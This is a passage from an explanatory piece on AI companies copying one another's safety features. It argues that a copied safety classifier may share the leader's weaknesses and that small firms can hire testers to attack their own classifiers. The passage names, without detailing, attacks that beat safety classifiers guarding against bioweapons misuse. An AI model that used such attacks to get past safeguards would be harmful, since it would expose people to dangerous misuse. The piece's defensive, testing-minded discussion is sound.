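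If its rival has published the reasoning behind the safeguard, the small company can check whether each step holds for its own product. Karnofsky now puts less faith in companies competing over the wording of their policies. Across the industry, he expects some companies to do good work because they have committed staff, and others to match the visible parts of it. If he is right, feature matching could spread good safeguards, but only to the extent that companies publish how those safeguards work and how well they performed in tests.

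When many companies copy the leader's classifier, an attack that beats it may beat the copies too. A copy may also work less well, since the new owner's model, languages and rules for exemptions will be different. A small company with little money for safety could spend it on hiring testers to attack the classifier in its own product. It can learn something from the result without knowing how likely a bioweapons attack is.
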